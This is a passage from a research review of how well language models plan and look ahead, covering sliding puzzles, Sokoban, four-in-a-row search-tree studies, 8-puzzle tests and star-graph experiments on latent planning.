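*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) has the clearest results for newer models. A sliding puzzle is a four-by-four board of numbered tiles with one empty square, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Some boards also had up to three blocked squares. Each model had to write the full list of moves in one response, without tools or feedback.

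Unlike Corrêa and colleagues, they knew the minimum number of moves needed to solve each board. They added up how far each tile was from its place. One move shifts one tile by one square, so it can reduce this sum by at most one, and no solution can have fewer moves than the sum. They kept only boards for which they had a solution of exactly that length.

The main set had 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Another 80 boards, all with two or three blocked squares, needed 50 or 60 moves. Each model tried every board three times.

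| Model | Solved, 10 to 40 moves | Solved with a shortest plan, 10 to 40 moves | Solved, 50 or 60 moves | Average extra moves in solutions, 50 or 60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 100% | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 100% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 100% | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 64.2% | 182 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 67.1% | 189 |
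| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 11.7% | 145 |

The top three models made no errors. Astra, an OpenAI model that the researchers list without a version number, wrote about 62,000 moves over its 1,200 answers, and every answer was legal and reached the goal. If the success rate must be at least 90%, these three models have a planning horizon of at least 60 moves in this puzzle, compared with 10 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5.

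This is direct evidence against a general limit of 25 or 30 moves. It is better evidence than the lift plan because a solver often has to disturb one tile to place another.

Two features of the test make it easier than it sounds. Every board in the test has a shortest solution in which each move brings a tile closer to its place. In sliding puzzles generally, even a perfect solver sometimes has to move tiles away from where they belong. The player can also reverse any move, so the puzzle has no dead ends.

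The models were much worse at finding short solutions, although the prompt asked for the shortest one. On the longest boards, Astra's answers averaged about 126 moves, more than twice the minimum. This pattern would be expected if the models used a reliable general method, such as placing the tiles row by row, but Cheng and Ling did not examine the models' methods. Astra would have failed on almost three quarters of the main set if only the shortest plans had been accepted, as in Monti and colleagues' corridor test.

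The weaker models rarely broke the rules. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 158 failures on the main set, 142 were sequences of legal moves that ended in the wrong position. Cheng and Ling treat these as failures of planning rather than execution. That distinction is doubtful in this puzzle, because a move is illegal only if it takes the gap off the board or into a blocked square. A model that tracks the gap correctly but loses track of the tiles will still make legal moves, and its error will look like a bad plan.

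### Sokoban in November 2026

Ordinary Sokoban remains hard for recent models, even on small boards. *Lost in the Grid* tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 levels with one to three boxes. The reference solutions took between 2 and 67 moves, with a median of 19. The models received each board as text and had to give the whole plan in one response, using at most three times as many moves as the reference solution. GPT-6.1 solved 66% of the levels and Gemini solved 80%.

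GPT-6.1 solved 77% of the levels with one box but only 53% of those with three. Levels with more boxes need longer plans and more pushes that the player can't undo, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

In separate tests of the skills involved, Gemini was right 99% of the time when given a list of up to 20 moves and asked where the player would end up. It also predicted the result of single moves perfectly. Its failures on whole levels are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the rules or losing track of the player, and the most likely cause is how it chooses moves. The cause is less clear for GPT-6.1, which was right only 87% of the time on the lists of moves. These tests used boards of up to eight squares a side, while some of the full levels were larger.

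Gemini solved 99% of mazes presented as text, which had the same rules as Sokoban but no boxes. The mazes had shorter solutions, at most 17 moves, but many of the Sokoban levels had solutions just as short. The difficulty of Sokoban seems to come more from the boxes, which can get permanently stuck, than from the length of the solution.

Together with the sliding-puzzle results, these results suggest that difficulty depends on more than the number of moves. The best models of late 2026 solved every sliding puzzle that needed 60 moves, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 failed between a fifth and a third of Sokoban levels that typically needed about 19. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models. Running Astra or Fable 5 on the Sokoban levels would show how much.

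### Picture puzzles and the missing rerun

Models also do poorly on the hard problems in two tests that present puzzles as pictures. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about shapes and connections, GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning problems but 18% of the hard ones. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) asks models to lay out routes that bring cars to their destinations. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% of the 200 hard puzzles at the first attempt, and GPT-6 Astra solved 19.5%.

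Misreading the images could explain some of these failures, although in *Lost in the Grid*, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well on Sokoban levels shown as pictures as on levels given as text. The mistakes in the car puzzles also suggest a cause other than vision. Weaker models often failed to connect a car to its destination at all. GPT-6.1 Sol usually managed that, but 59% of its failed first answers went wrong because of how the cars affected each other.

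None of these percentages converts into a plan length. There are no published results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on the competition tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, whose plans reach hundreds of steps. *LeanPlan* (2026), the closest later work on the same competition, used GPT-5.6 Sol to write search guidance for a classical planner, which then found the plans. The latest results for a model writing the plans itself on these tasks are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from May 2026.

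## Do models look far ahead when they choose a move?

Researchers have measured this most directly in four-in-a-row, where models typically looked no further than the opponent's reply, and anything deeper hardly affected which move they played. A valid plan of hundreds of steps doesn't show how far ahead a model looks, because the model can write one by following a set procedure. Studies of single choices are more informative. They mostly found that models looked only a short way ahead, though the models tested are now at least a year old.

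### Reading search trees out of written reasoning

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues described a tournament in which 27 models played four-in-a-row. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. A piece could go on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four. The researchers avoided chess and Go because training data contains so many games of each that a model might play from memory.

The results on search depth are based on 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full working was available. They don't cover GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest closed models of the time.

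GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves the player had considered. Suppose a model writes that it could play (2,4), to which the opponent might reply (1,3) or (2,2), or that it could play (0,3) instead. That tree has a breadth of two, because there are two candidate first moves, and a depth of two plies. To check the method, the researchers drew 140 trees by hand. GPT-5 found the same maximum depth in 98.6% of them and exactly the same tree in 75%, and most of the mismatches were small. Misread traces are therefore unlikely to explain the shallow search.

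The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, or roughly the model's own move and usually one reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48.

Models with larger search trees won more games. One model, gpt-oss-120b, also searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. To find out what kind of search helped, the researchers predicted each model's win rate from the breadth and depth of its search together. Breadth was a clear predictor (p = 0.0025), but depth added nothing detectable (p = 0.82). This evidence is limited because there were only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

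Breadth still plausibly matters a lot in this game. A player who overlooks the square that blocks an opponent's three in a row loses at once, and a player who considers more squares is less likely to overlook it. The researchers also found that models won more often if their choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats.

### How deeply people search

Chen and colleagues compare the figure of 1.78 with a depth of 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game. The human estimate comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), and the depth increases with skill.

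The two figures measure different things. The human figure comes from fitting a search model to people's moves, because nobody can see a person's search tree. The figure for language models counts only the lookahead they wrote down. If they also look ahead without writing it down, 1.78 is too low. The gap could be real, but its size is uncertain.

The comparison also depends on which people one chooses. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. A simulated player that looks only one step ahead, and weighs its own progress against the opponent's, generally matched the moves beginners chose. It also explained 81% of the variation in people's guesses about who would win a game they had never played, compared with 65% for a simulated expert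 that searched about five plies deep. The language models thus searched about as deeply as beginners do, which isn't surprising if they had seen little four-in-a-row in training.

People can also adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At every level, their first attempts best matched a simulated planner that looked only as far ahead as the problem required. The average planning depth in one game is therefore a poor guide to the greatest depth a player can reach, whether the player is a person or a language model.

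### Minimax backup

Searching ahead helps only if the result changes the first move. In a two-player game, the standard way to use the search to choose that move is minimax backup. The player scores the positions at the ends of the tree and passes the scores back toward the current position. At each position along the way, the player passes back the highest score if it is their own turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's, since the opponent will choose what is worst for the player.

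Here is a small tree with two candidate moves and two possible replies to each. Higher scores are better for the player.

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 and 6 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 2 and 4 | 2 |

Minimax chooses B, because the opponent's best reply leads to −4 after A but to 2 after B. A player who looks only at the position right after each move would choose A, which scores 5 there while B scores 3.

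A player can also mix the two approaches by giving the replies a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.1, move A is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−4) = 4.1 and move B is worth 2.9, so the player still chooses A. With a weight of 0.5, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 2.5. The player switches to B when the weight rises above 0.25.

### The short-sighted rule predicts moves better

Chen and colleagues used these rules to test whether the models' choices reflected the deeper parts of their trees. One rule applied minimax to the whole tree, and another used only the position right after each candidate move. They scored positions by features such as closeness to the centre and the number of two- and three-in-a-row patterns that a player could still complete. For each language model, they adjusted the feature weights to predict its moves as well as possible. They left out Llama 3.3 70B because it had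 produced too few usable trees.

The short-sighted rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 remaining models. On turns where only one rule predicted the move correctly, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When the researchers let the weight on deeper positions vary, the best value was close to zero for every model.

The trees still helped predict moves, since both rules did better than a third rule that ignored the tree and scored every legal square. For models that considered only a few squares, the choice of which squares to consider largely determined the move.

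The features might suit shallow search because van Opheusden and colleagues developed them to describe human play. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with 15 more general features. The short-sighted rule still fitted every model better, but the weight on deeper positions was no longer always close to zero. It was 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort. A weight of 0.44 would be enough to switch the choice from A to B in the small tree above, so saying that the models ignore deeper positions is too strong for at least one of them.

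The full-tree rule may also be at an unfair disadvantage. A model rarely follows all its candidate moves equally far, so the rule has to compare a position right after the model's own move with positions in which the opponent has already replied, which will often look worse. If a model examines its favourite move most closely, the rule may therefore score that move too low. The researchers showed with simulated choices that their method can usually tell the two rules apart if a player follows one of them exactly. That check doesn't show whether either rule accurately describes how a language model uses an incomplete tree.

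A player who looks only at the next position can still take account of the turn after it, without simulating that turn, by counting patterns. For example, three in a row with an open fourth square is a threat to win on the next turn.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

The pruning experiment doesn't depend on either rule. For three of the models, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph of reasoning by the candidate move it discussed and how many plies ahead it looked. They then deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened reasoning back to the model and made it choose a move immediately. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

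| Paragraphs removed | From the chosen move's branch | From the largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with first-ply paragraphs put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs put back too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision from the written reasoning changed the move at most 2.1% of the time, so the models weren't just copying their last sentence. Removing everything about the chosen move had a large effect, which shows that the written reasoning influences the choice. But restoring the paragraphs about the candidate move itself brought back nearly all of the original choices, and restoring the deeper lookahead as well added at most 2.1 percentage points.

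This is the best evidence that the models write down lookahead without using it. One weakness is that the researchers sorted paragraphs by the moves they mention. A paragraph such as "this square looks strongest" mentions only a first move, even if the model looked further ahead to reach that judgment. Putting that paragraph back would then also restore the benefit of the lookahead.

The other weakness is that the percentages average over many positions. Often a deeper look only confirms the first impression, so deleting the deeper look should change nothing, even for a perfect planner. Positions like the small tree above, where the reply reverses the ranking, are the informative ones, but the researchers don't report results for them separately.

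### One move at a time in the 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle is a smaller version of the sliding puzzle that Cheng and Ling used, with eight tiles on a three-by-three board. It has no opponent, so a player needs to foresee only the effects of its own moves. There are 181,440 solvable boards, and each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models on 50 random boards in November 2025. The models had no tools and had to write the whole solution in one answer. A solution of any length counted, but an illegal move or a return to an earlier board ended the attempt.

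The researchers tried three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added three worked examples, and the third showed the same examples solved by a simple search that scores each board by how far its tiles are from their places. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8%, 22% and 30% of the puzzles with these prompts. GPT-5-mini did as well with the rules alone but worse with the examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in all, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini failed mainly by making illegal moves, as did Llama with most prompts, which suggests that they tracked the board poorly.

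Models that failed got up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid board. The feedback came in three levels:

- The model received the board as if it were a new puzzle, with no comment.
- The model also learned what had gone wrong, such as which move was illegal.
- The model received that information plus the length of the shortest solution.

GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles when given the search prompt and the most detailed feedback. Each solution took an average of 24 minutes, about 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, where 21 moves would have been enough. Gemini and GPT-5-mini peaked at 18%, both without feedback on their mistakes. Extra attempts from a saved position seem to have helped them more than feedback did.

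The final test was meant to isolate the choice of moves. A program listed the legal moves, the model picked one, and the program updated the board and prompted the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided this, but 68% of its runs reached the 50-move limit. On average, it made almost 47 legal moves and brought the tiles only a combined total of about six squares closer to their goal positions.

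Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are bad at planning even when they don't have to track the state. But besides listing the legal moves, the test also made each request separate, with only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. A model that had worked out a 20-move solution could play only its first move and then had to start again, with no record of the plan or of earlier boards.

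The models had instructions not to undo their last move, but they could still get into longer loops. If three tiles keep circling in one corner of the board, the original position returns after 12 moves, even though no move undoes the one before it. A model with no memory of earlier boards can't detect the repetition.

GPT-5-Thinking's drop from 30% to zero suggests that losing its plan hurt it more than the list of legal moves helped. The test is still informative. A model that found the shortest solution from scratch at every move would have solved every puzzle, so these models evidently chose most moves by some weaker standard.

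The scores are out of date. In the October 2026 test described earlier, three newer models solved every board of a larger sliding puzzle. But those models wrote whole solutions, so their scores don't show how well they would do choosing one move at a time.

### Greedy choices and traps

A greedy strategy always takes the option with the best immediate score, without looking further ahead. In the 8-puzzle, a greedy player always chooses the move that brings a tile closer to its place. Sooner or later, the player reaches a board where every useful move takes a tile farther from its place, and turning back seems best.

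Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning in language models amounts to a greedy strategy, and they prove that such a strategy can fail arbitrarily badly. For example, if one action has the better immediate score but no later reward, and another leads to a large reward one step later, a greedy player takes the first action however large that reward is.

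Beam search, which keeps several partial plans at once, can also fail. If the player keeps the best eight plans and there are nine dead ends that look better than the good plan, the player drops the good plan before seeing its reward. Looking one step further ahead solves this example, but looking k steps ahead fails if the reward comes just after step k.

The experiments, published in January 2026, used questions that a model answers by following links through a database of facts. The researchers made sure that a correct path existed. They also identified traps, meaning first steps that score well at once but lead away from the answer or make the path much longer. They compared four ways of choosing the next link:

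| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Found the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates 16 paths up to three steps ahead, has a language model judge each whole path, and passes the results back to the first step. It then takes only that step before planning again. On the hardest set of questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B using FLARE did about as well as GPT-4o choosing greedily, or better.

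The methods rarely recovered from early mistakes, and explicit lookahead reduced those mistakes. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when forced into a trap. Those failures follow partly from the definition of a trap, since some traps make the answer unreachable.

The study provides less evidence about reasoning models than its title suggests. The language models in the question-answering tests were versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which don't have built-in long reasoning, and most questions needed only one to four links. More importantly, the greedy choices came from the researchers' program, which always took the link with the best immediate score. The experiment shows this is a bad way to choose, but it doesn't show that a reasoning model chooses this way when it can try out a move in writing and reject it.

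The proofs are similarly limited because they allow the immediate scores to contain no information about the future. If a model has learned scores that reflect what an action leads to, choosing the action with the best score can be an excellent strategy.

One comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that training can give an agent some lookahead. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, and a standard step-by-step prompt succeeded 61.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, so even by their account reasoning and planning are not entirely separate.

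### Systematic and wandering search

A model can also look far ahead and still miss the solution because its search is disorderly. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) calls a search systematic if every step follows the rules, the search reaches a solution, and every position it visits helps either to reach a solution or to rule out an alternative. It calls any other search wandering.

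They illustrate the cost with a tree in which each position offers two options. A systematic search will find a solution at any depth if it has enough time. A wandering searcher overlooks a needed option with some fixed probability at each level and never comes back to it. If q is the probability of not overlooking it, d is the depth and m is the number of solutions, then the chance of finding at least one is:

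1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 29% | 97% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

With ten solutions, the searcher seems nearly perfect up to a depth of 25 and then gets much worse, even though its rate of mistakes stays the same. This is another way a steady rate of mistakes can look like a sudden limit. The formula simplifies by treating the solutions as independent, when solutions on the same branch would be lost together.

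When there is only one solution, the formula is nearly the same as the one for slips in carrying out a known plan. A falling success curve therefore can't show whether a model makes mistakes in individual steps or overlooks options during its search.

The reasoning traces contain clear examples of wandering. In the 24 game, the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another model went back and forth between two ideas until it ran out of tokens. Wandering is inefficient, but it doesn't always prevent a model from solving the puzzle, as the first example shows.

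Lu and colleagues asked six models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list every distinct order of a set of items, some of them identical. All six eventually left out more of the orders as the number of possibilities grew, and smaller models did so earlier. The researchers conclude that current models wander through possible solutions instead of searching them systematically. But the length of the answers may partly explain the incomplete lists. Seven different items have 5,040 orders, which take 35,280 symbols to write, and the three smallest models had a limit of 32,768 tokens.

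### Failing to foresee or failing to use foresight?

To benefit from lookahead, a model has to think of a line of play, work out the resulting position correctly, judge that position, and let the judgement change its first move. The studies found problems at each step, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

In four-in-a-row, the models often didn't think of a longer line of moves, or at least didn't write one. Their maximum depth averaged 1.78 plies, so they had little deeper lookahead to ignore. The claim that models produce deep lookahead but fail to act on it therefore applies mainly to the models that searched furthest.

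Some models also predict positions badly. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could give the exact state of a game after five moves when the names in the rules were disguised. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 90% of the time in checkers and 55% in chess. Gpt-oss-120b, one of the models in the four-in-a-row tournament, was never right in either game, although it was right 80% of the time in a simpler game called Buttons.

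Chen and colleagues suggest that models may make short-sighted choices because they do better by ignoring such unreliable predictions of the future. This explanation is less convincing for four-in-a-row than for chess, because each move adds one piece to the board and changes nothing else. They also suggest that models may have learned to react to obvious threats instead of comparing future positions, or that the network can't pass values back reliably across a long text.

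Models can also abandon a promising line of reasoning before finishing it. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o1 suffer from underthinking* reports on a study of early reasoning models in which 70% of wrong answers contained at least one valid approach that the model hadn't fully explored. The models changed strategy far more often in wrong answers than in correct ones.

Overall, the evidence fits the idea that models habitually choose moves without looking far ahead better than the idea that they can't look far ahead. The pruning experiment suggests that some models write lookahead they don't use, but it tested only three models and averaged over positions where using the lookahead might have made no difference. The 8-puzzle test can't distinguish between the two explanations because it discarded any plan a model had made. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues,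 the greedy method had no lookahead to use.

A more direct test would use four-in-a-row positions in which the move that looks best loses by force a few plies later. Each model would choose a move twice, first on its own and then with the losing line written out correctly in the prompt. If a model chose better the second time, it would have been able to use the foresight but had failed to produce it. One that still chose the losing move would have failed to act on the line in the prompt. The test would also work with closed models, since it requires only their moves, not their hidden reasoning.

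## How far ahead can a model look without writing its reasoning down?

In a puzzle designed to measure planning without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 could look as many as seven steps ahead, though not reliably. Much smaller networks trained specifically to look ahead have managed about 20 steps, so this kind of network can compute more than seven. When writing ordinary text, models seem to prepare little more than the next few words.

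The search trees from four-in-a-row contain only the lookahead that models wrote down, so they don show how far a model can look ahead without writing. A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, the successive stages of the network, and can't run longer on a harder problem. A model that writes can take one step, read it back and take the next until its token budget runs out. Good written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of good latent planning, which is planning done without writing. To study latent planning, researchers either set a task in which a one-word answer requires lookahead or examine the network's internal activity.

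### A small star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the star-graph task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* as a minimal test of lookahead. Take a graph of ten numbered nodes, with node 7 at the centre and three branches leading away from it:

- 7, 12, 40, 3
- 7, 25, 8, 31
- 7, 19, 5, 22

The model doesn't see this layout. It gets a shuffled list of links:

8–31, 19–5, 7–12, 40–3, 7–25, 5–22, 12–40, 25–8, 7–19

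The prompt also gives the start node, 7, and the target node, 31. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu and colleagues ask the model only for the first node after the start on the path to the target, which here is 25.

The links near the start don't show whether node 12, 25 or 19 is the correct next step, because each appears in exactly two links, one to node 7 and one to a node farther out, and their numbers are random. A model that can only recognise the neighbours of node 7 has to guess among the three, so it will be right a third of the time.

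The easiest way to solve this problem is to work backwards from the target, node 31. It links only to 8, node 8 leads to 25, and 25 is next to the start. Working forwards is harder because the solver has to follow all three branches at once until one reaches the target. Xu and colleagues call this a three-step problem because the target is three links from the start, although tracing back from 31 to 25 takes only two.

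### Why the first models failed completely

Bachmann and Nagarajan had their models produce the whole path, not just its first node. They trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and Mamba, an alternative design, on up to 200,000 graphs of a single shape. The models learned the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose a branch at random, scoring about 50% with two branches and 20% with five.

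Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the standard training method, in which a model predicts each token of a correct answer after seeing all the correct tokens before it. In the small example, a model that has just seen 25 can predict 8 by finding the link 25–8. This shortcut works for every node except the first, so the model learns it and never needs to trace the path back from the target. They call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. To check for it, they supplied a random first node. The models then followed that branch to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the target.

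The model can therefore learn to look ahead only from the first node, which gives very little guidance because the answer doesn't improve until every step of the backward search is right. If each step could be any of ten operations, a four-step search would have 10,000 possible combinations, and a model with three of the four steps right would still do no better than chance.

Even small models trained from scratch learned the task when they were trained to write the path in reverse, from the target to the start. In that order, each node follows directly from the one before. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* therefore shows that a particular way of training fails, although the same networks can represent the solution. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found the same failure in ordinary next-token models, which stayed at about 20%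 accuracy on graphs with five branches.

### Three steps, five steps and seven

Xu and colleagues prevented the cheat by asking for only the first node. They also trained a separate copy of each model for each depth, so a copy learning five-step graphs had no easier graphs to train on.

The first experiments used a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters. It solved three-step graphs perfectly with two to five branches, but failed on four-step graphs with any number of branches. Quadrupling the number of layers didn't help, and neither did widening the network or adding attention heads (units that each look up information elsewhere in the text).

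This contradicts Bachmann and Nagarajan less than it seems to. According to Xu and colleagues, the earlier study didn't examine such shallow graphs. Its path length of five includes the start node, so each branch has four nodes, and at that depth the small transformer failed too.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned existing language models, meaning that they gave finished models further training on the task:

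| Model | Training graphs per configuration | Deepest graphs learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps |

The language models handled many branches much better than the small transformer, which failed on graphs with ten branches even at three steps. All the fine-tuned models solved such graphs. The number of steps the language models could handle improved far less. Graph size doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o failed on a six-step graph with two branches, which has only 13 nodes, while a three-step graph with ten branches has 31.

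The five-step limit is less consistent than the table suggests. GPT-4o was almost perfect on five-step graphs with two, three, five and ten branches, but did no better than guessing with four. Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect with four and five branches, but did no better than guessing with two, three and ten. A firm limit on depth shouldn't vary so irregularly with the number of branches, so some of these results are probably due to luck in training. GPT-4o also had only 100 training graphs, and more might have helped it solve deeper ones. Xu and colleagues doubt this, since extra data did not get the open models past their limits.

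The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they tested it using prompts with either zero or three solved examples. The table shows its accuracy on graphs with five branches, where guessing would give 20%. These accuracies are calculated from the researchers' scores, which adjust for guessing.

| Steps | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 55% | 91% |
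| 6 | 38% | 69% |

With examples, GPT-5.4 still beat guessing at seven steps but not at eight. Under the criterion behind the reported ceiling of seven, a model reaches a given depth if it does detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches. The statistical threshold is strict, because a guesser must have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing as well, but a model can meet it with low accuracy. On 100 graphs with ten branches, 26% is enough, compared with 10% for guessing.

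A standard of 90% accuracy would give a lower figure of four steps. Averaged over all branch counts, GPT-5.4 with examples got over 99% of four-step graphs right, but only about 88% of five-step graphs.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

No model that Xu and colleagues trained on six-step graphs learned to solve them. But some models trained only on five-step graphs could solve six-step ones, and they stayed above chance on even deeper graphs. Qwen 3-32B stayed above chance up to eight steps. For GPT-4o, the limit is given as eight steps in the abstract but nine, four beyond its training depth, in the main text.

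They conclude that discovering a strategy is harder than executing it. A model has to learn the whole backward search at once, because a partly correct search earns no credit. Once it has learned the procedure, it can handle a deeper graph by repeating the same lookup once more. The way accuracy changed during training supports this account. Accuracy typically rose to the level of guessing as the model learned to name any neighbour of the start. After that, it either jumped abruptly to nearly 100% or never improved.

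Execution has limits too. When fine-tuned models failed on graphs deeper than those they had trained on, they often named a node too far along the correct branch, such as 8 instead of 25 in the small example. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. The model seems to have worked backward from the target and stopped too soon.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained models to write out the nodes from the target back to the answer. All the language models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved nearly all the graphs, even at 20 steps, the greatest depth tested. The models could therefore read the list of links and follow it. But writing the nodes out requires much less computation in each forward pass, because the model needs only one lookup per node and can read the previous node from its own output.

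Xu and colleagues also tried to turn the written skill into a latent one. They taught the small transformer to write the full backward path, then removed the written nodes one at a time, starting at the target, until only the answer remained. It then solved six-step graphs with two branches, twice the depth it had reached without this training. With three or more branches, it still got no further than three steps. Two branches may be a special case, because a solver can follow one branch and choose the other if the target isn't on it.

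### Mixing easy and hard graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reached much greater depths in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million graphs whose shapes varied more than star graphs. Solving them took from 1 to 20 steps of lookahead, the most that would fit in the input, with every depth equally common. The model solved new graphs almost perfectly at all these depths. Xu and colleagues cite the result more cautiously, as at least 15 steps.

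The mixture of lookahead depths in the training data mattered as well as the amount of data. Another model was trained on the same number of randomly generated graphs, but most of them needed only one or two steps of lookahead, and the model did badly even on graphs that needed five.

Saparov and colleagues examined the successful model and found how six layers can cover so many steps. For each node, the model stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. If node 7's set contains node 8, and node 8's set contains node 31, merging them adds node 31 to node 7's set. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer instead of growing by one step.

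Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. Eight layers are therefore enough for 33 steps, while the eight-layer transformer of Xu and colleagues discovered a strategy for only three. The proof applies to networks wide enough to keep a separate record for every node, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a network can be capable of a deeper search than it learns in training.

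Saparov and colleagues trained a model on lookaheads of up to 12 steps, and it managed 13 and 14 but nothing deeper, so it had not learned a general-purpose search. As the graphs got larger, fewer training runs succeeded, and using bigger models didn't solve the problem. In the main experiments, the model could use the whole input when processing each token, whereas an ordinary language model can use only what comes before that token.

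Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to the easy graphs, which they say let a model learn a short search and then extend it. That is plausible, and it fits the failure of the model that saw few deep graphs. But Saparov and colleagues also used nearly 9,000 times as many graphs as Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer, so the easy graphs may not be the whole explanation.

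### Reading hidden states during ordinary reasoning

A puzzle that requires lookahead doesn't show how much lookahead models do when they can write out their reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, presented at the ICML conference. They trained a small additional network, or probe, to predict each of the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. The probe's input was the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each token, taken at each point in the chain of thought. If a model had a full plan at the start, a probe should be able to make these predictions early.

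The team used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks. In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit occurred an odd or even number of times in a long string. The smaller model worked through the string digit by digit. The probe's accuracy on the final answer was 51%, about chance, both when the model had two digits left to count and when it had one. After the last digit, accuracy was 97%. The model evidently did not work out the rest of the count in advance.

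Predictions of upcoming tokens also became less accurate with distance. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time at each of the next two positions, and accuracy generally kept falling up to the eighth. The exceptions were the odd-or-even task and Cycle, which asks whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. Reasoning on these tasks follows a regular pattern, so a probe can predict later tokens from the pattern even if the model hasn't computed the solution.

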